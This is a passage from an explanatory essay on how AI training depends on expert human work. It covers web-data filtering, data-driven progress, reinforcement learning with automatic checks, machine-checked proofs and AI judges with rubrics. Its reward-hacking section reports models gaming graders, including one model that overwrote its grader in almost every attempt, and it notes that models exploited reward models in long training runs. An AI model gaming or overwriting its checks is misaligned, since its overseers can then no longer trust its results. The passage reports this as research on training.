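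They also didn't test expert-produced data, synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which they think is behind many of the gains of the past two years. Their result ranks newer web corpora above newer recipes but doesn't compare either with expert-produced data.

### How a filter chooses pages

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, filtered the web. They started with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They extracted the text, dropped adult sites and pages that weren't in English, and removed near-duplicates within each snapshot. They also applied simple rules, such as discarding pages where hardly any lines end in punctuation. This left FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

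They then selected the most educational pages, in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, read 460,000 pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The researchers used 410,000 of these scores to train a classifier, a much cheaper program that predicts the score Llama would give. An existing model turns a page into a list of numbers v, and the classifier computes w · v + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b.
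3. The classifier scored every page in FineWeb, and the researchers rounded the results to whole numbers.
4. They kept the pages that scored at least 3.

A lesson on photosynthesis might score 4, and a hotel's booking page 0. The pages they kept form FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), it would have had 5.4 trillion tokens if they had also kept pages scoring 2.

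To see whether this helped, they trained models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, while the other model scored 33%. On ARC, a test of school science, the scores were 57% and 46%.

No doctor or lawyer rated these pages, but people chose the criteria Llama used to rate them. Penedo and colleagues prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. The filtered corpus has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, finance and law. So a filter that raises scores on general tests can remove some of the professional text that models are said to lack.

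The filter doesn't check facts either, so a clear lesson with a mistake in it can score well. This is the same problem as with plausible wrong answers. The classifier scored 82% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, but the test used Llama's scores as the correct answers, so the result measures only how well the classifier copies Llama.

Other papers have kept the method and changed the details. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied it to German pages, with a newer Llama model as the judge. For a Romanian corpus, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) combined 50 pages annotated by hand with 50 translated pages that already had scores, and used these 100 pages to choose which language model would label the rest. A small amount of human judgment can have a large effect here, because the filter applies it to billions of pages.

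### Letting benchmark scores decide

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) wanted to rely less on researchers' opinions about which pages are good. They took a model with a billion parameters that had nearly finished training and trained it on a final 10 billion tokens, with the text they wanted to test making up 30% of the mix. If the model's benchmark scores improved, they counted the text as good. Each test took about 110 hours on one advanced chip, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

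The text that passed included textbooks, plain-language explanations from Reddit, and pages that a language model had scored above 4. Wang and colleagues used it as positive examples for a fast classifier, which selected about a trillion English tokens from FineWeb. They then trained identical models on 100 billion tokens of each corpus:

| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
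| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

Which pages are useful depends on what the model is meant to do. Filtering helped most with school science and hardly at all with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. On CommonsenseQA, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did worse than those trained on the unfiltered pages. *SmolLM2* (2025) found a similar split between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, a corpus with more conversational text, and used a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

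Some of the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han report may come from selecting text that suits the benchmarks. UltraFineWeb chose its example pages by their effect on benchmark scores, and Patel and Han then judged the corpus on similar benchmarks.

A filter's advantage can also change with the length of training. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but that FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and two other benchmarks after 380 billion.

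### Millidge's case for data progress

Forecasters often attribute AI progress to a combination of more compute and "algorithmic progress", which in practice means whatever compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues that much of this remainder is progress in data. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter calls his the best argument they know of for this position.

Millidge compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says their designs and training set-ups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. He credits this almost entirely to larger datasets that match what people want models to do. He also thinks a model as large as GPT-4 would be much worse if it were trained on GPT-3's data. Nobody has released such a model, so an improvement in data is easy to mistake for the effect of scale. He admits he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence.

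The Epoch AI post adds a calculation that helps his case. Its writer guesses that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would make training about a million times more efficient, which seems too large a gain for the differences between the two designs to explain. But the writer isn't fully convinced that data explains the rest, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or a larger model's outputs still found very fast progress.

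But Millidge credits more than scraped data for the progress. He also counts synthetic data, RL environments, and questions and worked answers from people with doctorates and medical degrees, for which he says AI companies have paid billions of dollars. If he is right, data matters more than algorithms, and experts may deserve a good part of the credit. Patel and Han tested only the part of his claim that concerns public web corpora.

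Improving data also takes compute. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites efficiency gains of six to nine times from selecting, filtering and generating text, and recommends that open projects put at least 80% of their compute into such work. For a developer who follows this advice, the supply of good data depends partly on compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

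Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give most of the credit to something else. They trained small models with older and newer methods and measured the compute that each needed to reach the same loss. For each design they fitted a curve

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that they assume no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 0.067 for the older LSTM. Loss therefore falls faster for the Transformer as compute grows. To reach a fairly high loss, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times less.

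They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the methods they studied make training 3,360 times more efficient than it was with an LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of text accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining methods contribute a factor of 2.6.

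This appears to contradict Patel and Han's finding because the two studies mostly measure different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, and they looked for the best balance of model size and amount of text for every recipe, so their experiment leaves out both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues credit most. Other changes to models brought gains of a factor of 2.6 in one study and 3.7 in the other, so the two studies agree reasonably well that these gains were fairly small.

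Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data. They trained all their models on C4, an older web corpus, and measured loss on C4 as well. A low loss on C4 means that a model predicts ordinary web pages well, which is different from answering questions well. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb generally predicted C4 better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Judged by loss on C4, the filter that added 11 points on ARC would have seemed to make the model worse.

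Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test datasets. They estimate from earlier studies that better data contributed a factor of 3 or less, but call this estimate highly uncertain and cite Patel and Han as a sign that newer corpora could matter more. Their total is also uncertain, because their Transformers had at most 29 million weights. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, though the same two changes would still account for most of it.

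Neither study shows that data explains most progress once we include the growth of compute itself. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of nearly 5,000, compared with a factor of 12 from newer corpora.

### What the web would cost to write

Developers filter the web mostly to find skilled work that somebody has already done. Doctors, programmers and teachers wrote many of the pages that score well, and AI companies paid almost none of these writers.

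Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time to think or edit, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, writing the text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4.

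At these rates a word costs about a fifth of a cent, so FineWeb-Edu would cost about $2 billion, assuming three words for every four tokens. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 at the same rates, but its 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At that price FineWeb-Edu would cost nearly $800 billion. Most web pages need less care than an encyclopaedia, so the true figure is probably between the two.

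Kandpal and Raffel want developers to compensate the people who wrote this text. One objection they discuss is that an engineer who learns from a blog post owes its author nothing. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright law treats training the same way.

Their estimate shows how much human labour models depend on, but not which input is limiting, since developers got most of this text for free. It also suggests that contrasting scraped data with expert knowledge is misleading, because much expert knowledge reached models through the web.

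### When the text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that developers will use up the supply of free text between 2026 and 2032. It compares the growth of training datasets with the total stock of public text that people have written, and estimates when the two will be equal in size. The supply could run out slightly earlier if developers overtrain, which means training a model on more text than would make the best use of the compute, usually because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives 2028 as the date, or 2026 with heavy overtraining.

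Developers can train on the same text more than once. Kandpal and Raffel cite a study in which four passes through the same data did little harm. Four passes through FineWeb-Edu would provide 5.2 trillion tokens, about as many as a single pass with the threshold lowered to 2. But reaching 15 trillion tokens would take more than eleven passes. Patel and Han say that dozens of passes work worse than a larger corpus of lower average quality. Developers who filter more strictly run short of text sooner, so the largest training runs may benefit least from the methods that work so well in small experiments.

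Villalobos and colleagues expect that synthetic data, learning from fields with more data, and more efficient training could keep progress going. Developers can also turn pages they have already scraped into tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Making RL tasks from web pages

An exam with published answers is already nearly an RL task, and so is a code repository with a bug and tests for the fix. The people who wrote the exam or the tests did the expert work, usually for another purpose.

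Textbooks take more effort, since most of their text has no answer key. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a way to make one. A language model finds an important step in a passage, hides it, and writes several plausible but wrong alternatives. The model being trained has to pick the original step. In an invented example, the passage explains that penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls and therefore does nothing against a virus. The hidden step is "viruses have no cell walls", and one of the alternatives is "viruses repair their cell walls too quickly". To grade the answer, a program only has to check which option the model chose.

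The researchers made over 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science in this way. They also made tasks from raw web pages about cybersecurity, a field they say had no data for this kind of RL. They agree that a lack of checkable tasks holds RL back, and that gains level off when a model trains on the existing ones for a long time. But their remedy is to use more of the web, which doesn't require an expert to write each task.

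*Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) has a similar aim for subjects that rely on specialist knowledge. It notes that earlier efforts to produce checkable tasks in mathematics and code had trouble including such knowledge.

If the source page is wrong, the grader rewards the mistake. If one of the model-written alternatives also happens to be true, the grader penalises a correct answer. Picking the right step from a list is also easier than thinking of it, so a model could do well on these tasks and still be unable to produce the explanation itself. The method can only hide steps that an author wrote down, so it can't supply the unrecorded reasoning that AfterQuery wants from experts.

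## The view that automatic checks and compute can replace the human judge

A program can grade millions of a model's answers to a question like the penicillin one, so nobody has to read them. Some researchers conclude that wherever a program can check the work, developers don't need a human judge and can improve models mainly by spending more on computing power. They have strong evidence for this in mathematics and programming. How far the conclusion extends beyond those fields depends on how much other work a program can check.

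### How a model learns from automatic scores

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can use the same GRPO method as the chest-pain rubric, with a program as the grader. For example, the model might be asked "What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5?", and the program would check whether its answer is 1.

The model makes a group of attempts, say 16, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The reward r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

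GRPO then gives attempt i a group-relative advantage of

   A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes tokens more probable if they come from an attempt with a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so a correct attempt changes the model more when correct attempts are rare.

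Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion in one update, a rule called clipping stops the procedure from pushing it much further. Clipping matters for some odd results with random rewards.

The program doesn't check the working. There are only five possible remainders, so a model that guesses earns the full reward about a fifth of the time, and training then reinforces whatever nonsense came before the guess. The method can work because sound reasoning still earns the reward more often.

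### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented test of this approach is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL without supervised fine-tuning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers used no human demonstrations of reasoning and no preference data. They also avoided reward models, because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs. A program scored the answers and gave equal weight to whether the reasoning and the answer were between the right markers.

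DeepSeek's researchers did use a great deal of other human work. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. The RL tasks included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, programming problems and logic puzzles. People had written many of these questions and their answers. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they found it hard to check whether a proof is correct.

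The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. Judging them at one minute each would take a person about 44 years of full-time work. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its steps and go back to correct them, although nobody had given it examples of this in fine-tuning.

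Guo and colleagues then made a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with more human input. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more such examples, and people checked the results. Later stages added other fine-tuning examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
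| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages hardly changed the model's performance in mathematics but made it far better at following instructions and answering general requests. After the first round of conversational examples, the AIME score fell to 59.0, and Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of that dataset. These results support the view that a model can learn competition mathematics better from automatic scores than from imitating people, but they don't support it for ordinary requests, where R1-Zero was weak.

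Guo and colleagues say that the key is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" rather than large-scale human annotation, so compute is only one of the three things they name.

### Newer results in mathematics

In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad were too hard for AI to solve in real time. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said of the long proofs a model would have to produce in training. The next month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded its proofs.

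OpenAI has since moved on to unsolved problems. In May 2026 it announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from its GPT-6 Astra model on long-standing open problems.

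OpenAI has not explained in detail how it trained these models, so it is hard to say how much of this success came from automatic checks. A program can't grade an ordinary written proof by matching an answer, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* mentions techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models that judge proofs rather than from programs that compare answers with a key.

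### Wei's argument from easy checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a general reason to expect more of these successes. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. His "verifier's law" says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

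- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, not only pass or fail them

Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can test whether any proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so nobody needs to know the best answer in advance. Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on problems of this kind by generating candidates and keeping the best. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

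He supports the law by observing that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly test AI on easily checked tasks, those tasks will dominate the list of successes even if easy checking has little to do with why AI succeeded. His better argument is that a quick, accurate check lets a model learn from many more attempts in the same time.

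Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. Here his argument comes closest to the case for experts, because somebody has to prepare the key or the tests. The blogger Kim distinguishes problems that a program can check directly from those it can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. An expert has to define the goal of an eleven-hexagon problem, while someone has to solve every question in a competition set to produce the answer key.

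Some of Wei's examples don't meet his conditions. He says a new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Much of what doctors, lawyers and analysts produce is closer to these examples than to sudoku, where a solution is easy to check.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, known for his work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI can do without most human judgments and answer keys. VentureBeat quotes their claim that progress from supervised learning on human data alone "is demonstrably slowing". They want agents to learn from what happens when they act, and they expect this experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data", as quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the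 cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

Silver and Sutton object to more than the cost of human judges. They argue that a judge who scores a plan before anyone has tried it can reward only what she already recognises as good. An engineer, for example, might reject an odd-looking antenna that would receive signals better than any ordinary design. A model that learns from her scores would stop proposing such antennas, while one that learns from measured signal strength would propose more of them. If they are right, hiring better experts would help, but the model would still be limited by what those experts can recognise.

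According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the start of the new era to 2024, with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

Real consequences are hard to use as a check, however. A doctor's advice may take months to prove right or wrong, and nobody can try 16 treatments on the same patient and compare the results. Someone must also decide what to measure. If a hospital rewarded an AI system for short stays, patients could go home too early. Learning from experience works best where attempts are easy to repeat and the outcome is clear, in line with Wei's conditions.

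### Machine-checked proof

Formal mathematics meets most of those conditions unusually well. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a form that a computer can read. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't need an answer key, and it rejects proofs with gaps, including plausible ones whose flaws might take an expert days to find.

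Automatic checkers can check proofs on a scale that human referees couldn't match. An early Lean prover from OpenAI solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All ten of OpenAI's results from August 2026 came with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the files did not contain "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of an unproved step.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it has not released. They cover 372 families of results, some with several proofs or consequences of the same discovery. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. People still have to check the remaining proofs by reading them. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

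These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and the manuscripts cover only the results it judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The article also says that mathematicians have not confirmed the claims about famous problems. OpenAI had already said in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

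#### What the statement means

Even a complete Lean proof leaves work for a mathematician, because the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended theorem. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive" when translating it into Lean, then 0, 1 and 1 are a solution, and the kernel will accept a one-line disproof of the mistranslated statement. Conversely, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a result that looks impressive may have a trivial proof.

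These mistakes happen in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that found statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove. They also describe a system that translates answers to mathematics questions into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, even though each had a proof. A mathematician can often check a statement much faster than a proof, but she has to understand the subject well enough to notice a missing condition.

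#### Whether the result matters

Lean can't determine whether a result is new or interesting. A computer could prove true statements about arithmetic forever without producing one that a journal would publish. People chose the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, and many were worth solving because mathematicians had already spent years on them.

The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted says machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective verification, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group has also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Ken Ono of the AI start-up Axiom told Axios that his company pairs each machine-checked proof with one that people can read, which at least lets mathematicians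 learn something from it.

These limits matter less for training than for research. Proving a badly translated or dull theorem can still make a model better at proofs. Only statements with an easy loophole are likely to teach it bad habits. Developers may therefore need mathematicians to judge the value of a model's results, but far fewer of them to improve its ability to prove theorems.

### Gains from random rewards

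Some experiments from 2025 raised doubts about what models learn from automatic checks. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. Some had nothing to do with whether an answer was right. These are the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in percentage points:

| What earned the reward | Gain |
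|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

If random rewards produce nearly three-quarters of the gain, the answer key can't account for all of it. Shao and colleagues think clipping is part of the explanation. Suppose clipping takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20%. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9, low rewards can push it down to 0.72 before clipping stops the fall. But the probability can rise by only 11% before it reaches 1, so clipping never limits the rise. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, but clipping blocks only some of the downward pushes, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help with mathematics.

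Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. It couldn't do this for any problem on a benchmark released after the model. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems during pre-training, so random rewards may have made it better at recalling answers.

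To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. If Qwen were so good at mathematics that any reward would help, random rewards should have helped here too.

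Part of the original gain may reflect a low starting score rather than learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much worse when they used the standard chat format, so a starting score measured that way is too low and easy to improve on. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern about starting scores in several RL papers. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the team behind the random-reward study, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% with no training.

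Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even on uncontaminated data, so contamination may not explain the whole effect. They say that none of their training datasets appear in the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. That makes direct overlap less likely, but the model's training data could still include copies of the same problems from scraped web pages. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

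The dispute weakens much of the published evidence for RLVR, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. It matters less for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used a different base model and improved by 62 points on AIME 2024. But that exam took place months before DeepSeek released the base model, so the questions could have been in the model's pre-training text too. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence that accurate checks matter, though on a much simpler task.

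### Work that a program can't fully check

Outside mathematics, a program may fail to recognise a correct answer even when it has the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that simple answer-matching programs recognise 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science, where the same answer can take many forms. Better matching can reduce this problem, but other kinds of work present harder ones.

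#### Code that passes its tests

Wei says that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram is working properly, which is true only of what the layperson can see. Suppose a model writes a login system that stores every password in plain text. The system admits users with the right password, rejects everyone else and passes all its tests, so nobody notices the fault until someone steals the password file.

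A developer could add a test for this, and for any other fault an engineer thinks of. But some design choices are harder to test, such as whether the next engineer can understand the code. The software writer Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. Tests reflect what their author thought important, and published test suites often have faults. So an engineer's judgment may still determine what the model learns, even when a program does all the checking.

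Time also limits automatic checks. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long. Faster computers would help, so the case for replacing human judges in this area could become more convincing as compute gets cheaper.

#### Work with no agreed test

Two good editors may disagree about which version of a paragraph is better, and no answer key can settle it. Guo and colleagues say they couldn't build a reliable automatic reward for tasks such as writing. They used human annotation to create examples for these tasks and relied on reward models for general requests. They introduced rewards from these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of RL, because longer training with them led the model to exploit them.

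In much professional work, a program can check some parts but not others. In a legal brief, it can confirm that every cited case exists and that the quotations are accurate, but Mechanize's founders point out that it can't confirm that the argument is good. If developers reward only the checkable parts, they may get briefs with perfect citations and weak arguments. Models that grade by rubric could assess some of the rest, but using them again raises the question of who can recognise a good argument.

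#### Reward hacking

A check can also stop working because the model learns to get around it. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which models had to find a general rule that explained some examples. The grader checked only the labels the rule produced, so some models listed the label for each example instead. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

When a model can change its own grader, it can almost completely stop solving problems and hack the grader instead. In one experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up overwriting the grader in 99.9% of its attempts, while only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. Earlier in training, it had tried to overwrite the grader, failed and gone back to solving problems before it found a method that worked. Models did this most readily when they had little chance of earning the reward by solving the problem, which is worrying for developers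 who want to train on tasks at the edge of what a model can do.

Many loopholes are easy to close once somebody finds them. In a study of tool-use tasks, better-protected graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success rate. Finding loopholes is harder. An automatic detector improved when it could compare ten attempts at once, but it still scored no higher than 0.4 out of 1 on semantic hacks.

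Occasional checks by a trusted judge may not be enough either. Gupta and Joshi report on experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with faulty graders. Using a perfect grader on every tenth step let a stalled model keep learning, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Checking every second step in a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would mean judging about 2.7 million attempts, or 22 years of work for one person at a minute each. An expert would use her time much more efficiently by studying a sample of the model's attempts, finding the fault and having the grader repaired.

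## The view that AI judges and AI-made data can take over from experts

A language model could do much of this checking instead. It can read every attempt, including essays and medical advice that no program can score, and it was trained on more medical, legal and engineering text than any one person has read. Some researchers therefore expect models to take over both of the experts' jobs, judging answers and producing training data. For this to work, a model has to judge well enough to improve itself or another model, and its mistakes must not build up as new models train on its output.

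### Judging by written principles

Anthropic tried an early version of this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. In the first stage, the model answered provocative questions, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

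In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each question, and an AI judge chose between them using a principle. If the judge gave the first answer a probability of 0.8, that number became the label. A reward model learned from these labels before RL began, much as InstructGPT's had learned from contractors' rankings. People still compared answers for helpfulness, so the AI judge replaced only the human labels for harm.

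*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels for training models to write summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI labels to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%.

In both experiments, AI feedback replaced ordinary annotators. Most adults can tell whether an answer is insulting or a summary is readable. But a principle such as "choose the answer with the correct dose" doesn't help an AI judge that can't identify the correct dose.

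### Who writes the rubric

A rubric gives a judge more specific guidance, and models can apply one fairly well. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed model judges' scores for 100 writing tasks and agreed with about 90% of the scores. But the experts were shown each score and the reasons for it, so they might have agreed less often if they had scored the writing independently.

Writing a good rubric seems to be harder for models than applying one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. They chose pairs that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse answer is longer or sounds more confident. Two annotators wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Model judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric of their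 own, or with the human one. The table gives the percentage they got right for four of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Across all seven models, human-written rubrics scored 22 to 28 points higher than the models' own. The same model applied both rubrics, so the difference comes from the criteria.

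One question in the benchmark asks for Java code that converts database queries from one language to another in all cases. That is unrealistic, and the human rubric rewards an answer that says so and handles a stated subset. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and coverage of all cases, so the judge chose an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another question asks what savings of 120,000 will come to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes similar failures, in which a missing or vague criterion lets a factual error through.

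More compute didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when it used 8 human criteria instead of 2.

This is better evidence that rubrics need people than that they need experts. A careful non-expert could notice a missing interest rate, and more than a third of the questions are general chat. The pairs are also unusually hard by design, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Human criteria may also have some advantage because a verdict counts as "right" here if it agrees with a human preference.

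*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, suggests that a model-written rubric may do more harm than having no rubric at all. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, however, all seven models did better with their own rubric than with none. The survey also reports that different models write quite different rubrics, so which model a developer uses to write them may affect what the trained model learns to value.

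### Rubrics with less expert writing

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the gap on the same benchmark a few months later. They argue that models write criteria that fit any good answer, such as clarity, when a judge needs criteria that separate two close ones. So they showed a model pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and asked it what distinguished them. They collected the resulting criteria in a shared bank. To compare answers a and b to a question x, their method adds up

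F = Σ α_i(x) · w_i · z_i

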